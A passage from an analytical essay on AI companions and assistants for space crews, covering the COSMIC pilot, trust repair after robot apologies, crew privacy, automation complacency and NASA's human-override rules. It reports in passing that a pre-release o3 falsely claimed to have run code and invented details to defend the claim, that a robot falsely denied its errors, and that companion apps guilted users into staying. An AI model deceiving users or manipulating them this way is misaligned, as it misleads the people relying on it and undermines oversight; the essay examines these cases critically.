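NASA is more cautious. Alexandra Whitmire, who works on behavioural health there, told Loeffler that an AI companion might be a safe sounding board for some astronauts, but that the agency needs more evidence before recommending one. She does not expect it to replace contact with families or a crew that gets on well.

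### COSMIC at LunAres

Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues (2026), in *COSMIC*, describe a companion that analog astronauts have begun to use at the LunAres Research Station in Poland. The user talks to an animated face on a screen. Software transcribes her speech and deletes the audio, and a large language model writes a reply. The system keeps a short-term memory of the current conversation and a long-term memory of earlier ones, so it can refer to something she mentioned last week.

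A diffusion model, a program that makes pictures from random noise, generates the face's expressions and posture in real time to match the tone of the conversation. COSMIC can also start a guided meditation or take the user through the procedure for a simulated spacewalk. The researchers intend it for everyday stress and isolation, not as psychiatric treatment.

In the pilot, participants' average loneliness score fell from 40.4 before the mission to 36.6 afterwards, on a scale from 20 to 80. Their average stress score fell from 18.4 to 17.0. They also rated COSMIC on a list of qualities, some of which appear below.

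| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Friendly | 4.40 |
| Intelligent | 3.40 |
| Weird | 3.20 |
| Creepy | 2.60 |
| Trustworthy | 2.20 |
| Warm | 2.20 |
| Alive | 1.80 |
| Real | 1.40 |

The paper does not give the number of participants. Five is a reasonable inference, because every average is a multiple of 0.2 and the standard deviations match what five people giving whole-number ratings would produce. If so, their loneliness scores fell by a total of 19 points, and one person could account for most of that drop.

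The pilot also had no control group living through the same mission without COSMIC. Loneliness might have fallen anyway, because people who arrive at a station as near strangers often know each other well two weeks later, and stress might have fallen because the mission was over.

The ratings are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say whether the scale ended at 5 or 7. A 4.40 for friendliness is high if it ended at 5 but middling if it ended at 7. The same people rated COSMIC only half as high for trustworthiness. It did better on a separate trust questionnaire, averaging 3.62, which Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues call moderately positive. They conclude that it is beginning to work as a credible companion. That seems generous, since users rated it lower for warmth than for friendliness, and lower for trustworthiness than for weirdness.

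The participants may have noticed a friendly manner without taking it as a sign of goodwill, which would explain the gap between friendliness and trustworthiness.

For the main study, the researchers plan to recruit up to 30 analog astronauts, who will use COSMIC for at least 20 minutes a day over 14 days. They will compare the results with an older dataset from the University of Central Florida. Its participants had different crewmates and work, so either could explain a difference in loneliness. A better test would be to ask half of the LunAres crews to spend the same 20 minutes writing a diary, since a diary also gives a lonely person a way to express her thoughts.

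In a conference abstract, Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues (2026) describe a larger, 12-month study of 60 analog astronauts, with 30 minutes of conversation a day. They report that conversations grew longer over time and participants felt less isolated, but they give no figures and mention no control group. The longer conversations could mean that COSMIC was helping, or that its users were coming to depend on it.

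### Does a crewmate have to feel sorry?

One respondent in Anderson's survey thinks that a machine "can never be trusted to learn and improve" because it cannot feel bad about its mistakes, so a friendly face would not win this person's trust. The respondent also complains that AI systems state falsehoods confidently and then lie about having lied, which would get a human dropped from the crew early in training.

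The complaint about lying has some basis. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code when it had no way to do so. When users questioned these claims, it sometimes invented details to defend them. Newer models have replaced o3, but a crew would be right to test them for the same behaviour.

The argument about remorse depends first on the claim that feeling bad makes people improve. It often does, but the psychologist June Tangney and her colleagues distinguish guilt about an act from shame about oneself. Guilt tends to make people want to repair the damage, while shame tends to make them hide it or blame someone else. An astronaut who feels ashamed of having skipped an inspection may therefore be especially unlikely to report it.

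Aviation does not rely on remorse either. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional. The system works by making it less risky for pilots to be honest. Even a pilot who feels terrible about a bad landing needs someone to show her what she did wrong.

No one can prove the second claim, that a machine will never feel anything, because there is no accepted test for feeling in a machine. But the respondent doesn't need to prove it. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many apologies, so a model could produce a moving one whether or not it felt anything. Its apology is therefore very poor evidence of remorse, and a crew would be unwise to rely on it.

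The conclusion still doesn't follow, because engineers can correct a program and test it on the cases it got wrong. But the respondent has a point that users easily miss. When an astronaut corrects a language model, it may apologise at once and give the right answer for the rest of the conversation, but the underlying model has not changed. Unless the system stores the correction and retrieves it next time, it may make the same mistake and apologise again the next day. Apologising and learning usually go together in people but are separate processes in a machine, so the crew has to check whether the machine has learned.

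Another respondent in Anderson's survey would not let an assistant learn in flight, so that it stays identical to a copy on the ground that engineers can use to run simulations. Such an assistant would improve only when Earth sent an update, but the crew might still find it easier to depend on than one that changed every day, because the faults they had found would stay the same.

### Trusting and relying

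In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier explained why remorse seems to matter so much. She argued that trust is more than reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill, and that only someone who has trusted another can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, since he wasn't taking his walk for their sake.

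By Baier's definition, a crew can rely on an AI system but can trust it only if it has goodwill towards them. The usual definition of trust in machines does not require goodwill. The survey respondent seems to mean trust in Baier's sense. If so, the respondent may be right that a machine cannot earn it, but the crew may still have good reason to follow the machine's advice about a pump.

Remorse shows that a person knows they did wrong, gives them a motive to change, and shows the injured party that they matter. A fault report and a passed test can serve the first two purposes for a machine, arguably better than remorse does because people misjudge each other's sincerity, but they cannot serve the third. An astronaut whose assistant shared her husband's message with the whole crew might want more than a corrected setting, and the apology she wants would have to come from the people who built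 the assistant.

Two other respondents have roughly this kind of evidence in mind, and neither asks for the machine to care. One says that crews should come to trust AI "slowly with time and experience", as people did with other automated technologies. The other would be more comfortable with a system that had outperformed humans, even if it could not explain every decision.

Baier also proposed judging whether a trusting relationship is decent by asking whether it would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. Suppose an astronaut forgives her AI assistant because it sounds sorry, then learns that its designers chose the wording because it restored trust in trials. If she would then trust the assistant less, the apology worked only because she did not know why it was worded that way, and the relationship fails Baier's test.

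### What apologies do in experiments

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested a drone's apology on 64 civilians and 65 soldiers. Participants watched videos filmed from the point of view of someone searching an abandoned building, while a small drone scouted ahead and reported danger. On the second floor the drone wrongly said the way was clear, and the searcher met a thief or a smoking bomb. Half of the participants then heard the drone blame a faulty camera signal and apologize for putting them in danger, while the others heard nothing.

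On a six-point scale, the civilians' trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73 after the mistake. It then rose by 0.80 (nearly half the average loss) among those who heard the apology and by 0.34 (about a fifth) among those who did not. The apology explained about 8 percent of the variation in how far people's trust recovered (eta squared = 0.077).

The apology made no significant difference among the soldiers. Some said afterwards that soldiers will say "I was wrong" but seldom "I am sorry". This is a plausible explanation, and many astronauts have a military background. But Kox and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, so the apology may have had a similar effect on both even though it was significant only among the civilians. The apology also combined regret with a reason, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped the civilians.

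Warning people beforehand helped too. Each participant also worked with a drone that said how certain it was, for example that it was 70 percent sure the way was clear. After the mistake, the civilians trusted that drone 0.43 points more than the one that had made the mistake with no warning or apology. Unlike an apology, an accurate percentage lets the crew judge how much to check while there is still time.

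Whether an apology works also depends on what people believe about the machine. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, had 400 people check the boxes that a simulated robot picked from a stack. In four groups, the robot picked the wrong box three times in ten, then apologised, promised to do better, denied the mistake or said nothing, depending on the group. In a fifth group, it made no mistakes. Before the task, participants rated how capable they thought the robot was of having feelings.

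Participants who believed the robot had more capacity for feeling responded better to its apologies. For each extra point on the feelings scale, the change in trust after an apology was 0.44 points more favourable. The figure was 0.32 for a denial, about zero for a promise, and 0.15 when the robot said nothing, which was not significantly different from zero. The survey respondent who thinks machines feel nothing would therefore probably be among the hardest to win back with an apology. The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so some other trait, such as a forgiving nature, may explain part of the result.

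The result for denials is more worrying. The robot falsely told people that it had picked the right box and that something else must have gone wrong. If seeing feelings in a machine makes people more willing to accept a false denial, an expressive face could make a ship's assistant more dangerous. Esterwood and Robert warn that encouraging people to see feelings in robots may be deceptive, and that a successful trust repair can lead people to trust a robot that hasn't improved.

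Explanations may pose a similar danger. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which explanations restored the most trust when they blamed something outside the robot. An assistant trained to say whatever wins back a crew's confidence might learn to blame the sensors. However, *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that in other experiments robots did better when they apologised and accepted the blame than when they denied it. The same review reports that trust drops more sharply after a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair.

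An explanation is most useful when it includes something the listener can check. One message in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) attributes a wrong delivery to a smudge on the robot's cameras and adds that staff have cleaned the lens. An astronaut could check the lens. Another message only apologizes and promises that the mistake won't happen again, which gives the astronaut nothing to check. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) reports that users broadly prefer apologies that include an explanation, but disagree about what a chatbot should say after making something up. That may be because the true explanation is that the chatbot produces plausible text whether or not it has the facts, which is equally true of its next answer.

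None of these experiments shows that repaired trust lasts. Kox and colleagues measured trust one floor later, within about five minutes of video and before participants knew whether the drone's next report was right. Esterwood and Robert's sessions took 15 to 25 minutes. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants aged 18 to 24 lost their restored trust after a short period of reflection, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it. Participants over 30, as most astronauts are, gained less trust from successes and rated the robot clearly lower after failures.

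Repetition also weakens apologies. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after three errors, no strategy had fully restored people's belief in a robot's ability or integrity, and that denials did worst. But Esterwood and Robert found that apologies kept working through three errors among people who saw the robot as highly capable of feeling, though a crew on a two-year voyage would hear far more than three apologies.

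### Unease, irritation and resentment

Several of the specialists whom Bensch and colleagues interviewed disliked the idea of an assistant with emotions. A scientist called it "super creepy" when a machine looks nearly human but the technology isn't good enough. An engineer who had tried giving ChatGPT a personality could always tell it was simulated, and preferred no personality to an inconsistent one. These specialists support astronauts, and the three astronauts in the study may feel differently.

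Another engineer imagined an assistant that read his heart rate and spoke to him calmly when he was stressed. "That feels wrong to me," he said, though he thought he might get used to it. COSMIC similarly adjusts its tone and expression to the user's emotional state. The engineer's objection is that he would know the calm was a response to a measurement, and he might start to wonder what else the machine had measured.

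The same engineer also thought that some astronauts would love a joke every five minutes, while others would want military-style instructions and no small talk. A crew of four shares one cabin, so a joke that one person welcomes can interrupt another. Most of the interviewees preferred a neutral assistant, particularly in an emergency. CIMON's request to "be nice" during a malfunction suggests why, even though Alexander Gerst seems to have taken it in good humour.

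Resentment might have little to do with the machine's behaviour. The psychiatrist Nick Kanas and his colleagues studied crews on the Mir station and the ISS and found signs that astronauts redirect tension within the crew towards mission control. A companion that the agency chose and instructed could easily become another target. An astronaut who believes that planners have left too little time in her schedule may not appreciate it when their software offers her a breathing exercise. She may then stop listening to it about other things.

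### Whom the confidant tells

A companion is useful to a guarded astronaut only if she believes that what she tells it will stay private. In 2014, Jonathan Gratch's group at the University of Southern California had 239 people talk to an animated interviewer. Those who were told that a computer was running it were less afraid to disclose things, and showed more sadness, than those who were told that a person was operating it, because they thought nobody was listening.

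Gushin and Ryumin's proposed companion would comfort astronauts and monitor them at the same time. This is the double relationship Smith warns against, except that the companion is also the agency's monitor rather than a colleague. Smith reports that astronauts have given lack of privacy as a reason for not taking part in psychological research on the ISS. An astronaut who mentions panic could also lose a place on the next flight.

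COSMIC's researchers replace names in the conversation logs with codes. This protects a member of a five-person crew much less than someone in a survey of thousands, because a transcript that mentions her job, her children or yesterday's argument in the galley identifies her to anyone who knows the crew. In a small habitat, the others may also hear her through the wall. Smith notes that therapy by typing avoids that problem, and an astronaut could also type to a companion.

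An agency could keep the transcripts on a device that only the astronaut can unlock, and leave monitoring to a separate system that she knows about. The agency would lose some early warnings. But if she suspects that the AI she confides in reports to Earth, she will probably tell it she is fine, and the agency will lose those warnings anyway. She may also start to distrust how the ship's other systems use what she says.

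### When warmth replaces checking

COSMIC's designers want it to be both a confidant and a practical aid. They expect that combining spacewalk procedures with emotional support will help users trust it. This is a concern for calibrating trust, because good emotional support is no evidence that COSMIC knows spacewalk procedures, such as the right order for closing the valves on a spacesuit.

Training a model to be warm may make it less accurate. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five language models to answer more warmly. The warmer versions had error rates about 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on factual and medical questions, and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief. The problem was worse when the user sounded sad. They would therefore be least reliable for a lonely astronaut with a wrong idea about her medication.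 An agency could avoid some of this by giving the companion and the technical adviser separate software, names and voices, so that affection for one is less likely to spread to the other.

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term. In experiments that Julian De Freitas and colleagues published in 2025, talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching videos, largely because users felt heard. These results make the fall in loneliness in COSMIC's pilot more believable, but they can't show that COSMIC caused it.

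Longer studies are less encouraging. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, while COSMIC's users are meant to spend 20 or 30.

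Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute came closer to isolating the effect of the machine's manner by adjusting how strongly a model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. In their trials with more than 3,500 people, reported at the end of 2025, people became most attached to models that gave moderate encouragement, and came to see them more as a friend than as a tool. But a month of regular conversation brought no clear benefit to people's psychological or social health, so attachment is a poor measure of whether a companion is helping.

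In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that users tended to rate a conversation more favourably when it showed signs that the model could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in personal matters such as relationships.

These studies apply only partly to space crews. Their participants were members of the public, who could close the app and see a friend. Astronauts have passed psychological screening and have demanding work to do, which may protect them. A space agency also has no commercial reason to keep them talking. By contrast, De Freitas and colleagues found in another 2025 study that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional appeals to stay, including attempts to make them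 feel guilty for leaving.

In other ways a crew may be more vulnerable. Its members cannot go out and meet someone new, and every message home takes minutes to arrive. They could also do little if the companion changed. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users said they missed its personality, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. A crew near Mars would have to wait for people on Earth to notice the problem and send the old version, which might no longer work with everything else on board.

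Dependence would also affect people who never spoke to the companion. On Earth, if someone spends her evenings with a chatbot, her friends still have plenty of other people to talk to. In a crew of four, if one person prefers the machine, each of the others has two people to talk to instead of three.

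## Human override and whether crews can use it

An override is a person's ability to stop, reverse or replace a machine's action. It lets a crew use an AI system they do not fully trust, much as a brake pedal of her own lets a driving instructor ride with a learner. Nearly all the astronauts and analog astronauts who answered Anderson's 2025 survey wanted an override to be available at all times. The survey could not show whether they would be able to use it in an emergency.

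### What the crew members asked for

Anderson ran the survey for a doctorate in systems engineering. She sent it to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its analog astronaut office. Twenty-seven people started it and 25 finished it between 11 June and 29 July 2025.

Eight of the 27 respondents said they had flown in space, and 17 said they were analog astronauts. If all 17 came from the analog office, about a third of that office replied, compared with about one in seven of the astronaut office. The results therefore lean towards people who have experienced confinement in simulations.

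The survey described four situations in which a crew might use AI:

- **Life support:** the AI helps to control temperature, cabin pressure and humidity, and to ration food and water.
- **Routine checks:** it checks propellant, trajectory and equipment, and looks for damage inside and outside the ship.
- **A mild emergency:** carbon dioxide is rising because the main scrubber, which removes it from the air, has failed. The backup is running, and someone has to find out what is wrong with the main one.
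- **A critical emergency:** a micrometeorite has punctured the hull, air is escaping, and the crew could suffocate.

Anderson says the scenarios grow more severe, though life support is surely more serious than the routine checks that follow it. For each scenario, respondents chose how much the AI should do, how reliable and explainable it had to be, and whether a person should be able to override it. They also rated their confidence in these choices.

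None of the 27 respondents preferred a fully autonomous AI. Sixteen wanted people and AI to decide together, and 14 wanted people to decide with AI as a tool (at least three chose both). Across the scenarios, the most popular role was an assistant that carries out commands under supervision. Depending on the scenario, up to 92 percent wanted the system to be at least 99 percent free of errors, and up to 84 percent wanted its decisions to be fully explainable.

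Most respondents "somewhat" trusted AI in high-stakes settings, and few trusted it fully. They would accept only a minimal risk of AI failure in life support, navigation and emergency response, but a higher risk in scientific experiments. All of them wanted to help develop and train any AI system they would fly with.

The survey asked about each feature separately, so a respondent could ask for near-perfect reliability, full explanations and a permanent override at once. Engineers may have to choose, for example between a more accurate model and one that people can follow.

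### A margin of error for a random sample

Anderson gives a margin of error of 17.6 percentage points either way, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It comes from a standard formula:

E = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) × √((123 − 25) / (123 − 1)) = 0.176

The 25 is the number of people who finished the survey, and the 123 is the number who received it. The last square root reduces the margin slightly because the respondents were a fifth of the whole group.

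The formula is valid only for a random sample, but these 25 people chose whether to answer. Suppose that 49 of the 123 are keen on AI and 74 are not. If 17 of the keen people and eight of the others reply, 68 percent of the respondents will be keen, although the true figure is 40 percent. That 28-point error is well outside the stated margin. If Anderson had surveyed a much larger office with the same reply rates in each group, the margin would have shrunk but the error would not.

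Anderson acknowledges that people with strong opinions or a particular interest in AI may have been more likely to take part. The effect on the results is unclear, since both enthusiasts and worriers have strong opinions. The exact percentages deserve much less weight than the overall demand for an override, which is probably real because the people who did not reply would have to think very differently to reverse such a lopsided result.

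### The dissenter

The respondent who would settle for a system that had outperformed people doubted that the best systems could always explain their decisions. Accepting unexplained decisions is a minority view, but simple arithmetic supports it.

Suppose an assistant and an astronaut each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of equipment is safe. The assistant gets 90 right and the astronaut gets 80, and their mistakes are independent. On average they will disagree 26 times, and the assistant will be right in 18 of those cases. If the astronaut overrides it whenever they disagree, the crew will get 80 answers right instead of 90.

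Overriding the assistant helps only if she corrects more of its eight mistakes than she overrules of its 18 correct answers. A good explanation might let her tell which answers are wrong, as explanations seem to have done for people diagnosing uncertain spacecraft faults. So explanations could be useful to a crew even when the system usually outperforms them.

The dissenter's standard also depends on the situations in which the system has proved reliable. Another respondent doubted that anyone could foresee everything the first crew to Mars might meet. A 90 percent success rate on known faults is weak evidence of how the system would handle a fault nobody has seen before, and an astronaut might judge such a fault better.

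### NASA's rule and its exceptions

*Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) already requires that crews on NASA spacecraft be able to manually override high-level software and automation, including an automatic abort. The rule does not apply when switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophic event, such as a death or a permanent disability. NASA copied the rule unchanged from an older directive and intends to revise the standard for its Moon and Mars plans.

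The crew must also be able to steer the spacecraft by hand, except while it is climbing through the atmosphere with so little room for error that they could only follow the computer's path. If the launch rocket is about to fail catastrophically, the spacecraft must start the abort automatically because there is no time to wait for a human decision.

NASA (2026) revised its separate human factors standard in July and listed no material change to the section on automation. In that section, NASA requires that operators be able to safely override and shut down an automated system, and wants a human in "ultimate control of the vehicle at all times". But the section does not apply when harm would arrive too fast for a person to intervene.

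The respondents who wanted an override to be possible at all times were therefore asking for more than NASA promises. NASA's exceptions are sensible, since being able to stop an abort doesn't help a crew if doing so would kill them. NASA's software handbook goes further. It requires the functions that keep people alive to work without human help, and it requires designers to consider that the crew may be absent or incapacitated.

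A NASA presentation lists manual control among the few human-rating requirements that always cause the most argument. Some engineers would rather show by calculation that a system is reliable enough. NASA holds that nobody can validate such calculations well enough, so it still requires some features outright. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to a language model, whose failures are harder to list in advance than a valve's.

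NASA also does not count a system as giving manual control of the flight path if the crew can choose only from options offered by the automatic guidance. Anderson suggests that an AI that detects debris ahead should offer the crew several ways round it, because the quickest calculation might add months to the voyage. That would be useful, but under NASA's rule the crew would still need to be able to fly a route the AI had not offered.

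The strongest form of manual control bypasses the faulty guidance system altogether. One respondent asked what would happen if a micrometeorite went through the AI's server and all its backups. An override that runs on the same computer would be lost too. Even an undamaged assistant can fail to stop if it has to understand a spoken "stop" first, as Alexander Gerst found when he told CIMON to cancel the music.

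### A race against a closing hatch

Another respondent's answers about risk depended on whether an AI's mistake could cause injury faster than a person could reasonably prevent it. This suggests a simple test. An override works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until it is too late

The last chance for an override often passes well before the harm occurs. Suppose the micrometeorite in Anderson's last scenario has hit the laboratory, and the leak will make the air in the whole ship dangerously thin in ten minutes. The assistant correctly locates the hole and starts to close the laboratory hatch, which takes 20 seconds. It has not detected an astronaut who is still inside, hidden from the cameras by a rack.

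Once the laboratory has lost some air, the higher pressure on the other side will hold the hatch shut, and nobody will be strong enough to pull it open. The trapped astronaut might stay conscious for several minutes, but the commander has only 20 seconds to save her. The table gives invented times for the commander's response.

| Step | Commander at the panel | Busy elsewhere | Asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
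| Notice that the hatch is moving | 3 s | 15 s | 60 s |
| Understand that someone is inside | 12 s | 20 s | 45 s |
| Decide to stop it | 5 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| Reach the switch and press it | 5 s | 20 s | 30 s |
| Total | 25 s | 60 s | 145 s |

Even at the panel, the commander is five seconds late. The ship has an override that meets the rule, and it is useless.

If the assistant announced what it was about to do and waited 60 seconds, the commander would have 80 seconds to respond, which is enough unless she is asleep. The announcement would also give the astronaut in the laboratory a chance to get out. The wait would use up a tenth of the ten minutes. To give a sleeping commander time to respond, the assistant would have to wait more than two minutes.

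If a larger hole would make the air dangerous in 90 seconds, a 60-second wait and a 20-second closure would leave only ten seconds to spare. The assistant should then close the hatch at once, and the astronaut in the laboratory needs some protection other than the commander's override. A sensor that counts people in and out of the laboratory would protect her better than a larger override button.

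NASA requires an automated system to keep operations safe if a person does not take over when asked. In the leak, the designers are left with the hardest decision, which is whether the system should close the hatch, which may kill one person, or leave it open, which may kill four. The designers would have to settle this with the crew before launch.

The commander spends almost half of her 25 seconds at the panel understanding the situation, and a brief explanation could shorten this. She would learn nearly everything she needs from "Closing lab hatch, three people accounted for." A full account of how the assistant found the leak would take longer to read than the hatch takes to close. One respondent proposed a short explanation during an emergency and a detailed log afterwards, which fits the timing better than the "fully explainable" decisions most people asked for.

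Boeing badly underestimated how long pilots would take to override software on the 737 MAX. The software could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly because of a single faulty sensor. Pilots could stop it with two switches, and Boeing's safety analysis assumed they would react in about four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives.

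Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The pilots of the first had never heard of the software, so they had little chance of understanding what it was doing. The pilots of the second correctly used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the hand wheel that would have levelled it.

### Too little checking

People check a machine less when it usually works, which researchers call automation complacency. To override the machine in time, a crew must first notice the problem, and complacency makes this much slower than a designer might expect.

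In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to do two flying tasks by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, volunteers caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four fifths. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges missed very few. A busy crew with a dependable assistant would be most like the volunteers who caught about a third.

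Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found that complacency occurs mainly when people divide their attention among several tasks. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. They also described a related problem, automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice without looking for other evidence. Instructions and training had not reliably prevented this bias, and it affected people working in teams as well as alone.

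A 1998 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues showed how strongly automation bias can affect airline pilots. In a simulator, an automatic message falsely warned of an engine fire while the other instruments showed no sign of one. The pilots who received the message shut the engine down, and most of them later misremembered seeing at least one other sign of fire. If asked afterwards whether they had checked the machine, such a crew would confidently and mistakenly say they had.

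In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automatic diagnostic aid. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned that it could fail. Even so, they did not check everything they should have, and some students still followed a wrong diagnosis. An agency could apply this finding by letting crews catch real mistakes by the assistant before launch, and perhaps by staging a few more during the voyage.

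More recent evidence comes from medicine, where in 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 percent right and the most experienced about 46 percent. Experience helped, but highly trained people who could see the whole image still followed wrong suggestions more often than not.

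A crew also cannot notice what a machine does where they aren't looking. If an AI assistant working on the cooling loop also started adjusting the power supply, an astronaut watching only the cooling loop would be slow to override the change.

### Following a robot through smoke

People may notice that a machine is unreliable and still do what it tells them. Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested this in 2016 with a staged fire. A robot labelled as an emergency guide led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room. It drove straight there for half of them, but for the other half it first went into the wrong room and circled around. While each volunteer was completing a questionnaire, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm.

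The robot was waiting outside, pointing towards a back exit the volunteers had not seen before. They could have left by the door they had come in through, which had an exit sign. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier.

Robinette and colleagues then tried more obvious failures on 16 more people. Most followed the robot even when it had broken down on the way to the room and an experimenter had apologised for it. In the most extreme version, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway. Two of the six people in that group tried to go in, and two stayed beside the robot until the researchers fetched them.

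The volunteers may have suspected that the fire was staged, or assumed that a university would not let a robot lead them into danger. Either would make following the robot more reasonable than it looks. But in the group's earlier experiments on a computer screen, people were much more willing to abandon a robot after it made a mistake. Smoke and a noisy alarm seem to have made the volunteers less critical, which raises the concern that real danger may not improve a crew's judgement.

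In a later study, from 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people to identify enemies in briefly shown pictures and decide whether to fire on them from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. People had been told nothing to suggest that its opinion was reliable, but when it disagreed, they changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

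An astronaut would know her assistant far better than these volunteers knew their robots. She would also have more reason to obey it, because it would usually have been right.

### Skills that fade

People can override a machine only if they can do its job. NASA warns that more automation can leave people less aware of the situation and less skilled, even as it reduces errors and workload. It forbids designs in which a crew could not recover from an emergency or operate the system by hand if the automation failed.

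Thinking skills may fade sooner than manual ones. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. A commander would need these skills to understand what an assistant had got wrong.

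A 2025 Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that AI can have a similar effect within months. It covered experienced doctors at four centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so a heavier workload or a change in patients may explain some of the fall.

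A survey respondent who had worked as an engineer on old ships made the same point. Those ships had no AI, so the engineers had to understand, run and repair everything themselves. The respondent would let AI help with routine operations but keep a human engineer involved to preserve that knowledge.

Spaceflight itself may weaken a crew's skills too. Anderson mentions a study at NASA's Johnson Space Center of how well crews can take manual control in a simulated lunar landing after a spaceflight, and whether changes in balance and thinking affect their performance. An astronaut who could land the ship by hand before launch might not be able to after months of weightlessness.

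The collision on the Mir station in June 1997 shows that manual control can also cause an accident. The commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, was more than four months into his mission and was steering a cargo ship towards the station by remote control. He had poor information about its speed and distance, and it struck and punctured the Spektr module. The crew had to disconnect or cut the cables running through the hatchway before they could seal the module off, and the same cables would have jammed an automatic hatch.

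Regular practice is the obvious remedy, and a Mars crew would have time for it. They could run the ship's systems by hand for a day each month while the assistant only monitored. This would be somewhat less efficient and slightly risky, but it would show the commander how long her crew actually takes to do the work.

### "A computer can never be held accountable"

One respondent objected to machines making decisions, however skilled the machine. The respondent paraphrased a line usually attributed to a 1979 IBM training manual, that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so "must never make a management decision". Anderson prints the same line at the front of her dissertation. The respondent left out "management", which extends the ban to every decision.

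This argument is somewhat persuasive, because people who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to take care over it, and the people it harms have someone to question. In a laboratory study published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that volunteers made fewer errors from automation bias when they had to justify their accuracy or overall performance. Among the airline pilots Mosier studied, being told they were accountable made little difference, but those who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation.

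It can still be right to let a computer decide. If a rocket is about to explode, an automatic abort can save the crew even though the computer cannot be held accountable, and people can still answer for the choice to let it act. Engineers have to defend a spacecraft's design before the NASA Administrator certifies it to carry a crew.

Putting a person in charge can make accountability worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An inquiry might blame the commander in the hatch example for not using her override, even though she needed 25 seconds and had only 20.

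An astronaut who vents the wrong tank on a program's advice, with ten minutes to check it, had a real chance to prevent the mistake, so whether she had time to check is also a fair test of blame. Investigators would need to know what the machine displayed and when. NASA requires automated systems to record their performance and make the data available to the crew and the ground.

### A robot that fetches and a person who decides

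A 2026 medical robot from Google and NASA fetches equipment, while a human decides on the treatment. If the robot brings the wrong kit, the astronaut will probably notice when she opens the kit, and she can send the robot back before anyone is harmed. She can therefore override it easily, even if she isn't watching it closely.

Google and NASA had earlier developed software called the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant. MeriTalk describes it as helping a crew's medical officer or a flight surgeon make decisions. The Jerusalem Post reports that doctors rated its diagnoses as 88 percent accurate for an ankle injury, 80 percent for ear pain and 74 percent for flank pain. NASA also intended to let it operate equipment, for example to perform ultrasound examinations or give medication.

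Those two tasks need different safeguards. If an ultrasound picture is poor, someone can retake it in a few minutes. An override would come too late once a drug is in a patient's blood, so a person would have to approve the dose beforehand. At 74 percent accuracy, about one diagnosis in four would be wrong, which is too many for that approval to be a formality.

Even the robot that fetches equipment could influence a decision that officially belongs to a human. If software suggests appendicitis and the robot brings the equipment for it, the astronaut may find it harder to consider a kidney stone. She could guard against this by writing down her own diagnosis before she looks at the software's.

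Human override is weakest when the medical officer is the patient. The decision might then fall to a geologist with some first-aid training, who can overrule the software but has little medical knowledge on which to base that decision.
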